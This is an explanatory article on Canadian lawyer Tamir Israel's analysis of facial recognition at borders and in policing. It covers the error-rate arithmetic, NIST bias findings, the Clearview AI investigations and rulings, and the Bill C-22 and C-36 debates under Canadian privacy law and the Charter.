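# Tamir Israel on facial recognition, artificial intelligence and privacy law in Canada

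## Who Tamir Israel is, and the technology and law he writes about

Tamir Israel is a Canadian technology lawyer who directs the privacy, surveillance and technology programme of the Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA), a national rights organisation. From 2009 to 2022 he was staff lawyer at a public-interest law clinic at the University of Ottawa. In Canadian debates about artificial intelligence, he has mostly addressed facial recognition, software that recognises people from images of their faces. His *Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* (2020), a 163-page study of the technology at borders, concluded that governments should not adopt new systems there for the time being. In 2022 he testified to a parliamentary committee about police use of facial recognition.

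These arguments matter beyond facial recognition because Canadian agencies began using the technology long before Parliament considered a law written for AI. The passport office has used facial recognition on applicants' photographs since 2004. The Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), the government's proposed rules for private-sector AI, died when the session of Parliament ended in January 2025. Anyone who wants to restrain an AI system in Canada therefore argues mainly from older law, namely two privacy statutes and the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, which is part of the constitution.

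### From interception devices to Bill C-22

Israel became known for his work at the Samuelson-Glushko Canadian Internet Policy & Public Interest Clinic (CIPPIC). According to Just Security's author page *Tamir Israel*, he led the clinic's work on privacy, electronic surveillance, telecommunications regulation and net neutrality, the principle that carriers should treat all internet traffic alike. A profile for the Cyber Dialogue conference lists testimony to parliamentary committees, work on standards at the OECD and the World Wide Web Consortium, and interventions at the Supreme Court of Canada, in which an outside party argues a point of law in someone else's case. He also contributed to *Law, Privacy and Surveillance in Canada in the Post-Snowden Era*, a 2015 collection.

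*Gone Opaque?* (Israel and Parsons, 2016) examines IMSI catchers, devices that imitate a mobile-phone tower so that nearby phones connect to them. An operator looking for one suspect collects identifying data from everyone in range. Israel's co-author, Christopher Parsons, worked with the Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto. Their work was made harder because police forces would not say whether they owned the devices. When the Vancouver police refused to confirm or deny it, CIPPIC and the Citizen Lab intervened in the appeal on behalf of the digital-rights group OpenMedia (CIPPIC, *Report Calls for Greater Transparency, Proactive Control of IMSI Catchers*). In an intervention on the same question, Israel and Parsons argued that the public cannot debate a surveillance tool, and the law cannot constrain it, until the police admit to using it. Israel's writing on facial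 recognition starts from the same complaint about secrecy.

Tamir Israel left CIPPIC in 2022, according to the University of Ottawa's archived page *Tamir Israel*. The CCLA's staff page, *The Staff*, lists Human Rights Watch, the international rights organisation, among his earlier employers and describes him as still a consultant there, without giving dates or a job title. The page also doesn't give the date he joined the CCLA. When a House of Commons committee studied Bill C-27, the bill that contained AIDA, in 2023 and 2024, someone else spoke for the CCLA as interim director of the privacy programme, according to a transcript on openparliament.ca. The CCLA was publishing posts under Israel's name by June 2025, so he joined between that study and the middle of 2025.

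The date affects who gets credit for what. The CCLA has campaigned since 1964 in court, before legislatures and in the press. It had a position on facial recognition well before Israel arrived, and much of that position was the work of his predecessor, Brenda McPhail. CIPPIC also published briefs in its own name. Both organisations sign coalition letters too. On 18 June 2025, for example, the CCLA joined 39 organisations and 122 experts in calling for the withdrawal of Bill C-2, a border-security bill. A signature on such a letter is weaker evidence of one lawyer's view than testimony or a report under his own name.

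His largest current campaign is against Bill C-22, the Lawful Access Act. "Lawful access" is the Canadian term for powers that let police and intelligence agencies obtain communications and customer data from companies. In *Opening Remarks* to a House of Commons committee, Israel (2026) called Part 1 of the bill, on police access to data, a meaningful improvement on its predecessor, though still too broad. He asked the committee to drop Part 2, which would let the government require almost any digital service to build in surveillance capabilities and keep metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where.

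He objected to Part 2 for three reasons. First, it was too broad. Second, the bill's safeguard against "systemic vulnerabilities" had a gap, because a scanning tool on every user's phone could read messages before encryption and so would not count as breaking it. Third, it did not require a judge's approval. Police need a court order to make a company preserve one customer's metadata for 90 days, but under Part 2 the government could make the same company keep every customer's metadata for up to a year without one. (By October, after the House had passed the bill, Israel's campaign page *Bill C-22* (2026) put the limit at six months.) This comparison is about keeping records rather than reading them, so it does not show that police could search everyone's data without a warrant.

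The House passed the bill on 18 June 2026, with committee study, report stage and third reading all completed in a single day (Parliament Audit, *In a Single Day, the Lawful Access Bill Cleared Committee, Report Stage*, 2026). In November, Israel publicised an advisory opinion from the UN human rights office, which found several parts of the bill inconsistent with international standards (Israel, *UN Human Rights Watchdog Finds Proposed Surveillance Law (Bill C-22) Runs Afoul*, 2026). The Senate nonetheless passed the bill by 58 votes to 6 on 3 December, but its amendments sent the bill back to the House, and it is not yet law.

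Senator Tony Dean, who supports C-22, answered its critics by saying that police had sought such a framework for more than two decades and that the bill leaves end-to-end encryption alone. Senator Pierre Dalphond, another supporter, pointed out that its decryption clause follows an American statute. Geist (2026), in *I Obviously Believe It Can*, replied that the American statute covers telephone carriers and expressly excludes messaging services, which C-22 would include. Michael Geist, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, is himself a critic of the bill, but his point rests on the text of the statute. One amendment would require ministers to be satisfied that each obligation is necessary and proportionate. The government opposed it in the Senate, and the House must now decide whether to keep it.

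### How facial recognition works

A facial recognition system needs two collections of images before it can be used. Developers train the software to tell people apart using a large set of faces. The operator then assembles a reference set, often called a gallery, of images of known people, each linked to details such as a name or passport number. Developers should also test the software on faces that were not used in training, since a system can do well on familiar images and badly on new ones.

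The process begins with capture, when a camera records a face or someone submits a photograph. Travellers stand still and pose at Canadian airport kiosks, while other systems film people as they walk past. Israel writes that filming people in motion is faster but produces worse images. Poor light, an odd angle, a scarf or a blurred frame makes the later steps less reliable.

The next step is face detection, in which software finds the face in the picture and separates it from the background, without yet identifying whose face it is. The software usually crops the image and rotates it until the eyes are level, so that every face enters the following step in roughly the same position. If the software cannot find a usable face, the process stops. In his report, Israel counts such failures among the false negatives.

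The software then turns the face into a facial template, a numerical representation that it can compare with others. In current systems, the template is typically a list of a few hundred numbers produced by a neural network. The individual numbers don't plainly correspond to features such as the width of a nose. Training adjusts the network so that two pictures of the same person tend to produce more similar lists than pictures of different people do.

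Comparing two templates produces a similarity score, here taken to run from 0 to 1. Someone has to choose a threshold, and the system declares a match whenever the score reaches it. The threshold determines how often the system produces false positives, where it matches images of two different people, and false negatives, where it fails to match two images of the same person.

Suppose a tester runs ten comparisons. Five pairs show the same person and score 0.95, 0.91, 0.84, 0.74 and 0.63. The other five show different people and score 0.78, 0.66, 0.45, 0.31 and 0.20. The two groups' scores overlap, as they do in practice, because a bad photograph of the right person can score lower than a good photograph of a lookalike.

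| Threshold | False negatives (5 same-person pairs) | False positives (5 different-person pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 2 |

No threshold in this example eliminates both errors. Better software or cameras can separate the two groups of scores further, but with any given system the operator can reduce one error only by increasing the other. A single "accuracy" figure therefore means little without the threshold and both error rates.

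Whether a false positive or a false negative does more harm depends on the task. In a one-to-one comparison, or verification, the system checks a face against one stored image, such as a passport photograph. A false negative sends an honest traveller to an officer for a manual check, while a false positive lets an impostor through on someone else's document. In a one-to-many comparison, or identification, the system compares a face against a gallery of images to identify the person. If the gallery is a list of suspects, a false positive can put an innocent person under investigation.

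The size of the gallery also matters, because every stored face is another chance of a false match. If a system wrongly matches two strangers once in 100,000 comparisons, an impostor checked against a single passport photograph has a 0.001 per cent chance of passing. When the system searches for someone who is not in the gallery, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*, where *f* is the error rate per comparison and *N* is the number of stored faces, assuming that the comparisons are independent. With 10,000 faces, that chance is about 9.5 per cent. With a million faces, the search should return around ten wrong people and is very unlikely to return none. Operators can compensate by raising the threshold, which produces more false negatives, or by having the system return a short list of candidates for a human to judge.

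Identification also differs from verification in that it doesn't require the person's cooperation. Verification starts with a claim the person has made, usually by handing over a document, whereas identification can work from a distant camera or an old photograph. For this reason, Israel regards systems capable of identification as more intrusive, and the objection would stand even if the software never made a mistake.

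### The law that applies

Which Canadian law applies depends on who is using the system. For companies, the main federal statute is the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), in effect since 2001. It covers personal information that organisations collect, use or disclose in the course of commercial activity, though Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own statutes for much of the private sector. Its central rule is that a company needs a person's knowledge and consent unless an exception applies. Consent is valid only if the person could reasonably be expected to understand what they were agreeing to. Even with consent, the purpose must be one that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Facial recognition is hard to reconcile with these rules because a camera can take a template from a passer-by who doesn't know it is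 there.

Federal institutions, including the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) and the border agency, fall under the Privacy Act, which dates from 1983 and relies much less on consent. An institution may collect personal information that relates directly to its operating programmes or activities, and may generally use it for the purpose for which it was collected or a consistent one. The Act does not require the institution to show that the collection is necessary or that the benefit justifies the intrusion. Critics of government facial recognition therefore often ask for a proportionality test, which would require the institution to show both and would also consider whether a milder measure would be enough. Provincial and municipal police forces fall under provincial privacy laws instead.

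The Privacy Commissioner of Canada oversees both federal statutes. The Commissioner can investigate on a complaint or on the office's own initiative, compel evidence and publish findings, but cannot impose a fine or order an organisation to stop. Under PIPEDA, the Commissioner can take a case to the Federal Court, which can make binding orders. Under the Privacy Act, the Commissioner can go to court over little more than refusals to give people access to their own files. After a complaint by OpenMedia, on whose advisory board Israel now sits, the Commissioner spent 18 months investigating the RCMP's use of IMSI-catchers. OpenMedia's *Privacy Commissioner's report calls on the RCMP to increase transparency* (2017) reported that six deployments without a warrant had violated the Charter. The investigation revealed facts that the police had kept to themselves, but the Commissioner's remedy was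 a recommendation.

The Charter binds governments, including every police force, but not private companies. Section 8 protects everyone against "unreasonable search or seizure". Courts first ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy. If so, the state's action counts as a search, and it is reasonable only if a law authorises it, the law is reasonable, and officers carry it out reasonably. Courts presume that a search without a warrant is unreasonable. The first question is especially important for facial recognition, because police can argue that people show their faces in public all day. Privacy advocates answer that being seen by strangers differs from being identified through a database.

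Section 15 guarantees equality before and under the law without discrimination, including discrimination based on race, sex or age. A claimant need not prove that anyone meant to discriminate, because a rule or practice that appears neutral can breach the section through its effects. Error rates that differ between demographic groups therefore raise a constitutional question.

Section 1 allows governments to place reasonable limits on Charter rights, but the limits must be "prescribed by law" and the government must justify them. Under the test that the Supreme Court set in *R. v. Oakes* (1986), the government must show that the measure has an important objective, is rationally connected to that objective, impairs the right as little as reasonably possible, and has benefits in proportion to its harm. An agency that adopts a surveillance tool without clear legal authority will have trouble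 meeting the "prescribed by law" requirement, which comes before the *Oakes* test.

PIPEDA, the Privacy Act and the Charter are all in force in December 2026. The government tabled Bill C-36 on 15 June 2026. The bill, still pending, would replace PIPEDA with the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Karadeglija (2026), in *Ottawa to introduce privacy, clean drinking water legislation this week*, counted it as the Liberal government's third attempt to update the statute. The bill would recognise privacy as a fundamental right, according to CP24's *Ottawa introduces privacy bill covering children's data, right to request deletion* (2026). According to Stan (2026), in *Canada proposes privacy overhaul that would curb surveillance pricing*, it would also treat children's data as sensitive and restrict surveillance pricing, which means setting a customer's price from data about that customer.

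C-36 is a privacy bill rather than a new AIDA, but it also affects AI. According to Parliament Audit's *Canada's New Privacy Bill Carries the Biggest Penalties in Its History* (2026), the bill includes rights against automated decision-making and fines of up to $25 million or 5 per cent of global revenue. A new digital regulator would take over enforcement from the Privacy Commissioner and also oversee online safety. Global News reported in *How the federal government's proposed digital regulator would work* that experts were divided over the plan. The bill was still before Parliament in September. In *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, Rijo (2026) expected the autumn sitting to decide the bill's outcome.

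Even if C-36 passes quickly, Parliament Audit expects the new rules to take effect only around 2030. The bill addresses the private sector, so it would leave the Privacy Act, which covers the RCMP and the border agency, largely unchanged.

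## The 2020 report on facial recognition at the border

*Facial Recognition at a Crossroads* is a legal and policy study. Israel took most of his error rates from American government testing and audits, and ran no tests of his own. He argued that even small error rates affect many people because so many cross the border, that the errors affect some groups more than others, that agencies overstate how much time the technology saves, and that systems built for the border end up being used for other purposes. He concluded that the current use of facial recognition at borders is probably disproportionate. The evidence is much stronger for some of these claims than for others.

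### Errors at scale

A border agency applies the same software to nearly everyone who lands, so a low error rate still produces many errors. Statistics Canada counted 33,874,557 air arrivals in 2019, or about 92,800 a day. Israel combined that number with the error rates of a system that US Customs and Border Protection runs, which were 0.0092 per cent for false positives and 2 per cent for false negatives. (One of his footnotes gives the second rate as 98 per cent, which is the share of successful matches.)

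- 33,874,557 × 0.000092 ≈ 3,116 false positives a year
- 33,874,557 × 0.02 ≈ 677,491 false negatives a year

Together, these come to a little under 1,900 errors a day. In a November 2020 article for Policy Options, Israel wrote of "thousands of errors on a daily basis", which slightly overstates his result for Canada.

The multiplication is correct, but it illustrates the effect of volume and does not estimate what happened at Canadian airports. The American system compares each face with a gallery of expected passengers (one-to-many), whereas Canada's kiosks compared each traveller's face with the photograph in their passport (one-to-one).

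The false-positive figure is especially hard to apply to passport checks. A false positive can occur there only when someone presents another person's passport, and nearly everyone carries their own. If one arrival in 10,000 were an impostor, a 0.0092 per cent rate would let one through about every three years. Israel himself quotes the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which tests commercial algorithms, as saying that only the false negative rate matters where impostors almost never try to get through.

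The false-negative figure applies better to the border, because any honest traveller can fail to match. However, the leading one-to-one algorithm in NIST's May 2020 results missed only 0.42 per cent of true matches between visa photographs and border images. At Canadian traveller volumes, that rate would mean about 142,000 failures a year, before allowing for worse cameras and lighting in a real airport.

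For the effect of gallery size on one-to-many systems, Israel reports NIST's March 2020 results for the leading algorithm, with the threshold set so that 0.1 per cent of searches produced a false positive:

| Faces in the gallery | False negatives |
|---|---|
| 640,000 | 0.16% |
| 1.6 million | 0.18% |
| 3 million | 0.21% |
| 6 million | 0.54% |
| 12 million | 4.51% |

The extra misses occur because a larger gallery requires a higher threshold. False negatives rose by about a third between 640,000 and 3 million faces, then more than eightfold between 6 million and 12 million. Four other top algorithms had miss rates of 5.4 to 10.5 per cent at the largest size. Canada had 23.79 million travel documents in circulation in 2017–18, so a search of every passport photograph would have gone well beyond the range that NIST tested. A search limited to one flight's passengers would fall far below that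 range. Developers have improved their software since 2020, so the table is evidence of how gallery size affects errors, not of the error rate of a system bought now.

Two of the report's smaller calculations are wrong. In a note on how errors accumulate, Israel multiplies 6 million comparisons by an error rate of 0.000001 per cent and gets 60 per cent instead of 6 per cent, overstating the risk tenfold. In a table comparing the two kinds of system, the one-to-one row lists 9,950 enrolled travellers, with 42 missed and 9,885 recognised, but the last number should be 9,908. Neither mistake changes the finding that one-to-one comparison is more accurate.

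### Unequal errors

The report cites NIST's 2019 study of demographic differences, in which one algorithm, visionlabs_007, falsely matched Black women almost 20 times as often as white men, American Indian men 50 times as often and American Indian women 120 times as often. Israel chose this algorithm because it was among the best performers on border images and had relatively small differences between groups. NIST set the threshold so that the algorithm would falsely match white men once in 100,000 comparisons, then measured the other groups at the same setting, using high-quality police mugshots.

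| NIST's label | False match rate | False matches per 100,000 comparisons | Relative to white men |
|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 0.001% | 1 | 1 |
| Black women | 0.019% | 19 | 19 |
| American Indian men | 0.05% | 50 | 50 |
| American Indian women | 0.12% | 120 | 120 |

The ratios are large partly because the baseline is tiny. Even for American Indian women, the algorithm correctly rejected 99.88 per cent of comparisons between different people. The absolute risk of a false match is therefore small in a single passport check, but not in a search of a million faces. If all those faces belonged to the same group as the person searched for, these rates would produce about 10 false matches for a white man and 1,200 for an American Indian woman.

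Israel acknowledges that false positives at a passport kiosk help impostors. False negatives delay honest travellers, and their rates varied much less between groups than false positive rates did. The same algorithm missed 0.44 per cent of white men, 0.64 per cent of American Indian men and 0.60 per cent of American Indian women. On lower-quality images meant to resemble border photographs, it missed 0.51 per cent of travellers from African and Caribbean countries and 0.40 per cent of those from Eastern Europe.

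In this evidence, the ratio of about 1.3 applies to an honest traveller at a Canadian kiosk, and the ratios of 20 and above apply when an agency searches faces against a watch list.

The false-negative and false-positive gaps also seem to have different causes. NIST found that bright backgrounds in the border images often left darker faces underexposed. In American mugshots, taken under controlled lighting, Black subjects had the lowest false-negative rate of any group. Better lighting might therefore close much of the false-negative gap, but it would not remove the false-positive gap, which NIST measured on good photographs.

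Israel cites research suggesting that more diverse training data would not eliminate every difference either. He also reports that a few one-to-many algorithms had only small racial differences in false positives on mugshots, though NIST had not tested them on border images. This variation between products is a good reason to measure bias before buying a system, but it gives less support to his suggestion that bias will persist whatever an agency does. Ratios from one 2019 algorithm also cannot describe the equipment in use in 2026.

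The British Home Office launched its online passport photo checker even though its own user research had found that people with very light or very dark skin had trouble getting it to accept their pictures. It judged the overall performance good enough. Israel found a similar reliance on overall figures in Canada, where the published assessment of the passport office's system gave a single success rate with no breakdown by group.

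### Overstated efficiency and the inspection kiosks

The main benefit agencies claim for facial recognition at the border is speed. Israel argues that they calculate it from the algorithm's accuracy when they should count how many travellers get through without an officer's help. His main example is an American pilot project at nine airports in late 2017, in which the system matched 98 per cent of the photographs it compared but confirmed the identity of only 85 per cent of departing passengers.

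He describes this as a false negative rate of 15 per cent in a real airport against 2 per cent in testing. That misreads the audit he quotes, which does not show that the algorithm became seven times worse in an airport. The 98 per cent figure also came from real boarding passengers, and much of the shortfall had little to do with face matching. There were too few staff, network connections failed and there was too little time before some flights. Some passengers had no usable reference photograph, and the system had trouble with younger and older travellers. The pilot shows that a process can be unreliable even when its algorithm is good.

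The evidence supports the report's narrower point about efficiency. In later American testing, the system matched 98 per cent of the images it captured but failed to capture a usable image of 20 per cent of eligible travellers, so it cleared about 78 per cent of them. Germany's automated gates turned away 5.6 per cent of travellers, less than half of them because of face matching. Israel adds that agencies should compare facial recognition with other ways of saving time, as well as with a fully manual line. Vancouver's airport had substantially cut processing times with data-entry kiosks that did not use facial recognition. This may be his best efficiency argument in a proportionality test, because it identifies a less intrusive measure.

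Canada's kiosks are harder to assess. The Canada Border Services Agency (CBSA) began installing Primary Inspection Kiosks at major airports in 2017. A traveller completes a customs declaration and poses for a photograph, which the kiosk compares with the image stored on the passport's chip. The traveller then takes a printed receipt to an officer. An internal CBSA assessment from 2017 found that about 10 per cent of travellers went to secondary inspection, a closer examination by officers, and that the kiosks made most of those referrals.

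According to CBC reporting that Israel cites, travellers from Iran, Jamaica, Chad, the Philippines and Nigeria were referred disproportionately often. This could be related to the NIST results, but Israel is inconsistent about how firm the connection is. In one place he writes of a "potential correlation" with face-matching errors. Elsewhere he writes that kiosks "have been shown to drive" the unequal referrals, but only that facial recognition "might contribute".

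The cautious version is right because kiosks can also refer people for what they declare or for past customs violations, and officers review the referrals. If the kiosks had missed 2 per cent of travellers, as the American system did, and sent all of them to secondary inspection, that would still account for only a fifth of the 10 per cent. Determining whether face matching caused the disparity would require the kiosks' error rates and the reasons for referral, both broken down by nationality. CBC obtained a CBSA report on face matching at the kiosks, but the agency had blanked out whole pages and refused to discuss the details, citing national security and the integrity of the border process. Because of this secrecy, the charge of discrimination remains unproven and the CBSA cannot rebut it.

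### Repurposing

The last step of the argument would apply even if the software were perfect. Facial recognition systems are easy to build at borders, because courts allow the state more intrusion there, travellers can't easily refuse, and passport offices already hold good photographs tied to checked identities. Once such a system exists, Israel argues, other agencies will find uses for it that would not have justified building it.

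This had already happened in Canada with driver's licences. British Columbia's public insurer added facial recognition to its licence database to catch fraud, and the province's privacy commissioner later found that the insurer had also been using the database to identify people in photographs from the police. Under the CBSA's privacy assessment for its kiosks, police can likewise request information case by case.

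Israel also pointed to Australia when he spoke to Vice in October 2020. In 2017 Australia's federal, state and territorial governments agreed to build a hub through which agencies could query one another's identity photographs. One service would make one-to-one comparisons to verify a claimed identity for government offices and some businesses. It had started in 2016 with only immigration-related images. A second service would make one-to-many comparisons, so that police could submit a still from a security camera to identify the person in it. Israel objected that the 2019 bill to authorise the hub did not limit these searches to serious crimes or require individual suspicion.

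That bill never became law. Australia's Identity Verification Services Act 2023 permits one-to-one checks by government and business, but largely confines one-to-many searches to protecting people with legally assumed identities, such as undercover officers and protected witnesses. Border photographs became part of a general identity service, as Israel had warned. Parliament did not approve the broad police search tool, which worried him more, and this suggests that legislation can stop such repurposing.

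His other main example was the Known Traveller Digital Identity, a World Economic Forum proposal that Canada and the Netherlands were piloting. A traveller would create a profile on a phone, have an official check it against a passport, and then collect confirmations from banks, universities, hotels or doctors. Facial recognition would link the traveller to the profile, and travellers who shared more of it with border officials could be processed faster. In its 2018 plan, the Forum proposed extending the scheme to health care, banking and voting.

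Participation was voluntary, but Israel doubted that it would stay voluntary in practice if enough airports and companies came to rely on the scheme. In 2020 the scheme was still a pilot. The plan is good evidence of what its designers wanted, but it doesn't show that the wider uses were ever introduced.

### What the report recommended

Israel recommended that governments adopt no new facial recognition systems at the border for the time being, and that they re-examine the proportionality and racial bias of the ones they already had. CIPPIC's press release, *Report Calls for a Reset as Facial Recognition Transforms Border Crossings* (2020), called this a moratorium. Israel expected the older algorithms at borders to be substantially worse than the best ones NIST tested, so a freeze on new systems without a serious review of existing ones would leave the worst software in use.

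The trade publication Biometric Update counted 17 recommendations. Most set conditions for governments that went ahead with facial recognition anyway. The central one was a dedicated statute for each system, which would state the system's purpose and whether it may make one-to-many comparisons, and forbid other uses, including use as evidence in court.

Canada's kiosks had no such statute. The CBSA had not publicly identified its legal authority for their facial recognition, and Israel inferred that it relied on its general power to make travellers report to customs. It was unclear whether travellers could decline facial recognition. Parliament had been more careful in 2018, when it let the agency collect information about people leaving Canada but limited it to the types listed in the Customs Act, which do not include biometrics.

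Israel also wanted the law to set maximum error rates, both overall and for demographic groups. Agencies would publish their results before launching a system and every year afterwards. This would have settled the dispute about the kiosks. Checking for racial bias would be difficult, however, because a passport gives nationality, sex and age but usually not race. An agency would have to use nationality as a rough substitute or collect more sensitive data.

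He preferred decentralised storage, such as keeping each photograph on its owner's passport chip, to a central database. A single breach of a central database can expose everyone's data, and an agency can more easily search one for a new purpose. He also said systems should delete the captured image after making a facial template, because templates generally work only in the software that produced them, while any system can use a photograph. Under his proposals, an independent regulator, preferably the Privacy Commissioner, would have to approve changes to the core of a system. Otherwise, an agency could get approval for a passport check and later turn it into a watch-list search.

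### The case for border biometrics

In 2022 the National Security and Intelligence Review Agency (NSIRA), a federal watchdog, completed a review of biometrics at the border that covered the CBSA, the immigration department, Transport Canada and the RCMP's supporting role. According to the backgrounder to NSIRA's *Study of the Government of Canada's use of Biometrics*, the government uses biometrics to identify people with more confidence than other methods allow, and they play a fundamental role in screening foreign nationals and identifying air passengers.

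This argument is reasonable, and the CBSA's most intrusive known experiment shows its appeal. In 2016 the agency tested live cameras that compared passing travellers with a database of thousands of foreign nationals whom Canada had found inadmissible, more faces than any officer could memorise. When the system found a likely match, it alerted an officer, who could confirm it and send the traveller to secondary inspection.

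Unlike the kiosks, this system used one-to-many comparison to check people who had not presented themselves to a machine. Israel noted in 2020 that the CBSA had published neither the results nor any further plans. According to a July 2021 Globe and Mail headline in CIPPIC's list of later coverage, the system was used on millions of travellers at Toronto's Pearson airport. Even a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent per search would produce about 1,000 false alerts for every million people, nearly all of them about travellers who were not on the list.

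In June 2021 CKOM, a Saskatchewan radio station, carried a story on the CBSA's plan for a dedicated biometrics office. The agency also wanted to consider voice recognition and location tracking for people who must report to it. Israel called it encouraging that the CBSA was taking a proactive and systematic approach. By January 2022, according to Biometric Update, the agency was arguing that its plans could help flag drug and gun smugglers, and saying that it was working with the Privacy Commissioner's office. Ann Cavoukian, who runs a privacy research centre, replied that travellers should consent and know how the government would use their images.

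Israel told IT World Canada in October 2020 that Canada had so far adopted facial recognition less intrusively than other countries. His biggest complaint was that the CBSA would not release the kiosks' error rates, and he saw no operational reason for the refusal. The agency's security argument has some merit, since an impostor could benefit from knowing which groups the software confuses most often. But American auditors have published the false positive and false negative rates for their border system, and a 2018 presentation on Germany's airport gates gave the trade-off between the two for the algorithm the gates used.

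## Police facial recognition, Clearview AI and police use of AI

Clearview AI is an American company that sells police a search engine for faces. It took its photographs from the web, whereas a border agency compares travellers with photographs they gave to a government. According to the Court of Appeal for British Columbia in *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (2026), Clearview's software copies faces from public pages on sites such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube, along with each page's title and address, and makes a facial template from each face. A police officer uploads a picture of someone they want to identify, and Clearview returns matching images with links to their sources. The company keeps the data indefinitely and does not ask for consent.

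In 2020, Israel reported that Clearview AI's gallery held 3 billion images. By 2023 it held 30 billion. Even with 3 billion images, each search would return one wrong picture on average if the software wrongly matched strangers just once in every 3 billion comparisons.

### Israel's argument about consent

Israel argued against Clearview in a short case study in the September 2020 border report, a few months before Canadian regulators published their own case against the company. Clearview had never asked anyone for consent, so it needed either implied consent or a statutory exception. Under PIPEDA, a company can sometimes infer consent from the circumstances, but not when the data is sensitive, when a real risk of harm remains, or when people would not reasonably expect the use.

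Clearview offered an opt-out, but Israel argued that it came too late to amount to consent. The company never told people that it had their pictures, and anyone who found out had to send in an image of a driver's licence or passport to have them removed. Clearview probably needed some photograph to find the person's face in its database, but that does not explain why it required an identity document.

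Israel also argued that people post pictures for social or professional reasons, and that police face searches have little to do with either. Most platforms prohibit scraping, the automated copying of their pages, and he took this as a further reason why users would not expect it. The terms of use are only modest evidence of what users expect, since few people read them, but his argument did not depend on the terms. A facial template is sensitive data, and he held that a tool for identifying anyone threatens anonymity too seriously for a company to infer consent.

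That left the exceptions, but the one for "publicly available" information covers only a short list of sources, such as telephone directories and some publications. The exceptions for law enforcement are written for cases where an agency has made a request, whereas Clearview copied the pictures and made the templates before any police force had asked about the people in them. This last point may be the most useful part of Israel's argument, because it would apply to any company that builds a database first and looks for police customers afterwards.

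Israel overstated one point when he wrote that the Charter prevents police from identifying people "in the absence of probable grounds". Police can lawfully identify people without such grounds in ordinary situations, such as a traffic stop. He cited *R. v. Spencer* (2014), in which the Supreme Court protected the identity of an internet subscriber, and a legal opinion on street checks, where officers stop people and record their details without suspecting them of a crime. Both support a right to some anonymity, but neither was about facial recognition.

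### What the regulators found

The privacy commissioners of Canada, Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia investigated Clearview together. In February 2021 they concluded that it had broken privacy law in all four jurisdictions. They recommended that it stop serving Canadian clients, stop collecting images of the faces of people in Canada and delete the ones it had. Clearview had already left the Canadian market in July 2020, but it rejected the other two recommendations as unjustified and impossible to carry out.

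Clearview AI's main defence was that the images were public. The commissioners answered that a social media page differs from a magazine, book or newspaper because its content changes and users keep some control over it. They added that users would lose that control if every public web page counted as a publication.

The commissioners also found that Clearview had no reasonable purpose for collecting the data, partly for reasons Israel had given. Police searches were unrelated to why people posted their pictures, and the data was extremely sensitive. Israel had relied on the platforms' terms of use, while the commissioners could point to cease-and-desist letters from Google, Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and LinkedIn. They gave more weight than he did to the harm a false match or a data breach could cause people who would never be connected with a crime.

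Clearview replied that its tool helps the police and benefits the public, and that the police, not the company, cause any harm that follows a search. This reply has some force when officers investigate a suspect badly, but it doesn't address the company's conversion of billions of images into templates, which it stores whether or not anyone searches for the people in them.

The federal commissioner's second report, on the RCMP, followed in June. According to the Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Police use of Facial Recognition Technology in Canada and the way forward* (2021), the RCMP bought two Clearview licences in October 2019 and made hundreds of searches through at least 19 accounts, some of them free trials. It first told the Commissioner, wrongly, that it was not using Clearview, and later said publicly that it had used the tool mainly to identify and rescue child victims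 of online sexual abuse. It could not satisfactorily account for the vast majority of its searches.

The Commissioner found that the RCMP had breached section 4 of the Privacy Act, which lets an institution collect personal information only if it relates to the institution's own programmes or activities. In his view, an activity must be lawful to qualify, so the RCMP could not collect information that a vendor had gathered illegally. The RCMP disagreed, arguing that section 4 contains no express duty to check whether a vendor gathered its information lawfully and that such a duty would be unreasonable.

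The RCMP had a fair point about the wording, as the Commissioner's own request that Parliament "clarify" the duty suggests. Its argument about the burden is less convincing, because it still agreed to assess outside suppliers' data practices and had already set up a programme to review new investigative tools. Israel's 2020 report had been more cautious than the Commissioner, saying that data a company obtained in breach of PIPEDA "may be more likely" to attract Charter protection when the state collects it.

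### The courts on "publicly available" faces

The three provincial commissioners can issue binding orders, and in December 2021 the Alberta and British Columbia commissioners ordered Clearview to comply. The company challenged both orders, and a similar one from Quebec, in court. So far, the courts have upheld the orders but disagreed about consent.

The British Columbia Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal on 18 February 2026. It held that provincial law applied even after the company stopped doing business there, because its software continued to collect British Columbians' faces. The court found it reasonable to treat social media differently from newspapers and books, whose readers do not write most of the content. It also upheld the finding that Clearview lacked a reasonable purpose.

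Clearview's claim that it could not comply was hard to reconcile with its agreement, in Illinois litigation, to take steps to stop collecting residents' faces and to block searches of those it already held. It told the British Columbia commissioner that it couldn't do the same in the province, but did not explain why. The order requires only "best efforts" to stop collecting faces and to delete those already collected.

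The Alberta Court of King's Bench had taken a different view of consent in May 2025, when, according to Canadian Lawyer, it found that the province's definition of "publicly available" information violated freedom of expression. The definition left out nearly everything on the internet, including posts people had chosen not to restrict, so it also affected search engines and harmless uses of data. The court struck out the words that tied "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers.

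A company in Alberta therefore doesn't need consent to collect personal information that people post without privacy settings. But as Blakes' *Alberta Court Expands Scope of the Publicly Available Exception to Consent Requirement* explains, it must still have a reasonable purpose. That requirement is why Clearview failed to quash the order even though it won its constitutional argument. The ruling also matters to other AI companies that collect web data. Teresa Scassa, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, explained its relevance to the regulators' investigation of OpenAI (Scassa, in *New Clearview AI Decision has Implications for OpenAI Investigation*).

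The two courts do not quite contradict each other, because the British Columbia court did not decide whether the rule itself violated freedom of expression. It held that the Charter could guide its reading of the rule only if the wording was ambiguous, and it agreed that the wording was clear.

The court rulings best support Israel's conclusion that Clearview's service was disproportionate and therefore inappropriate, since both courts upheld orders that rested partly on the lack of a reasonable purpose. His consent argument is consistent with the British Columbia ruling. In Alberta, it no longer applies to unrestricted posts, because if no consent is necessary, it doesn't matter whether the opt-out came too late or whether users expected the copying. His point about context is still relevant there, but as a reason to consider the purpose unreasonable.

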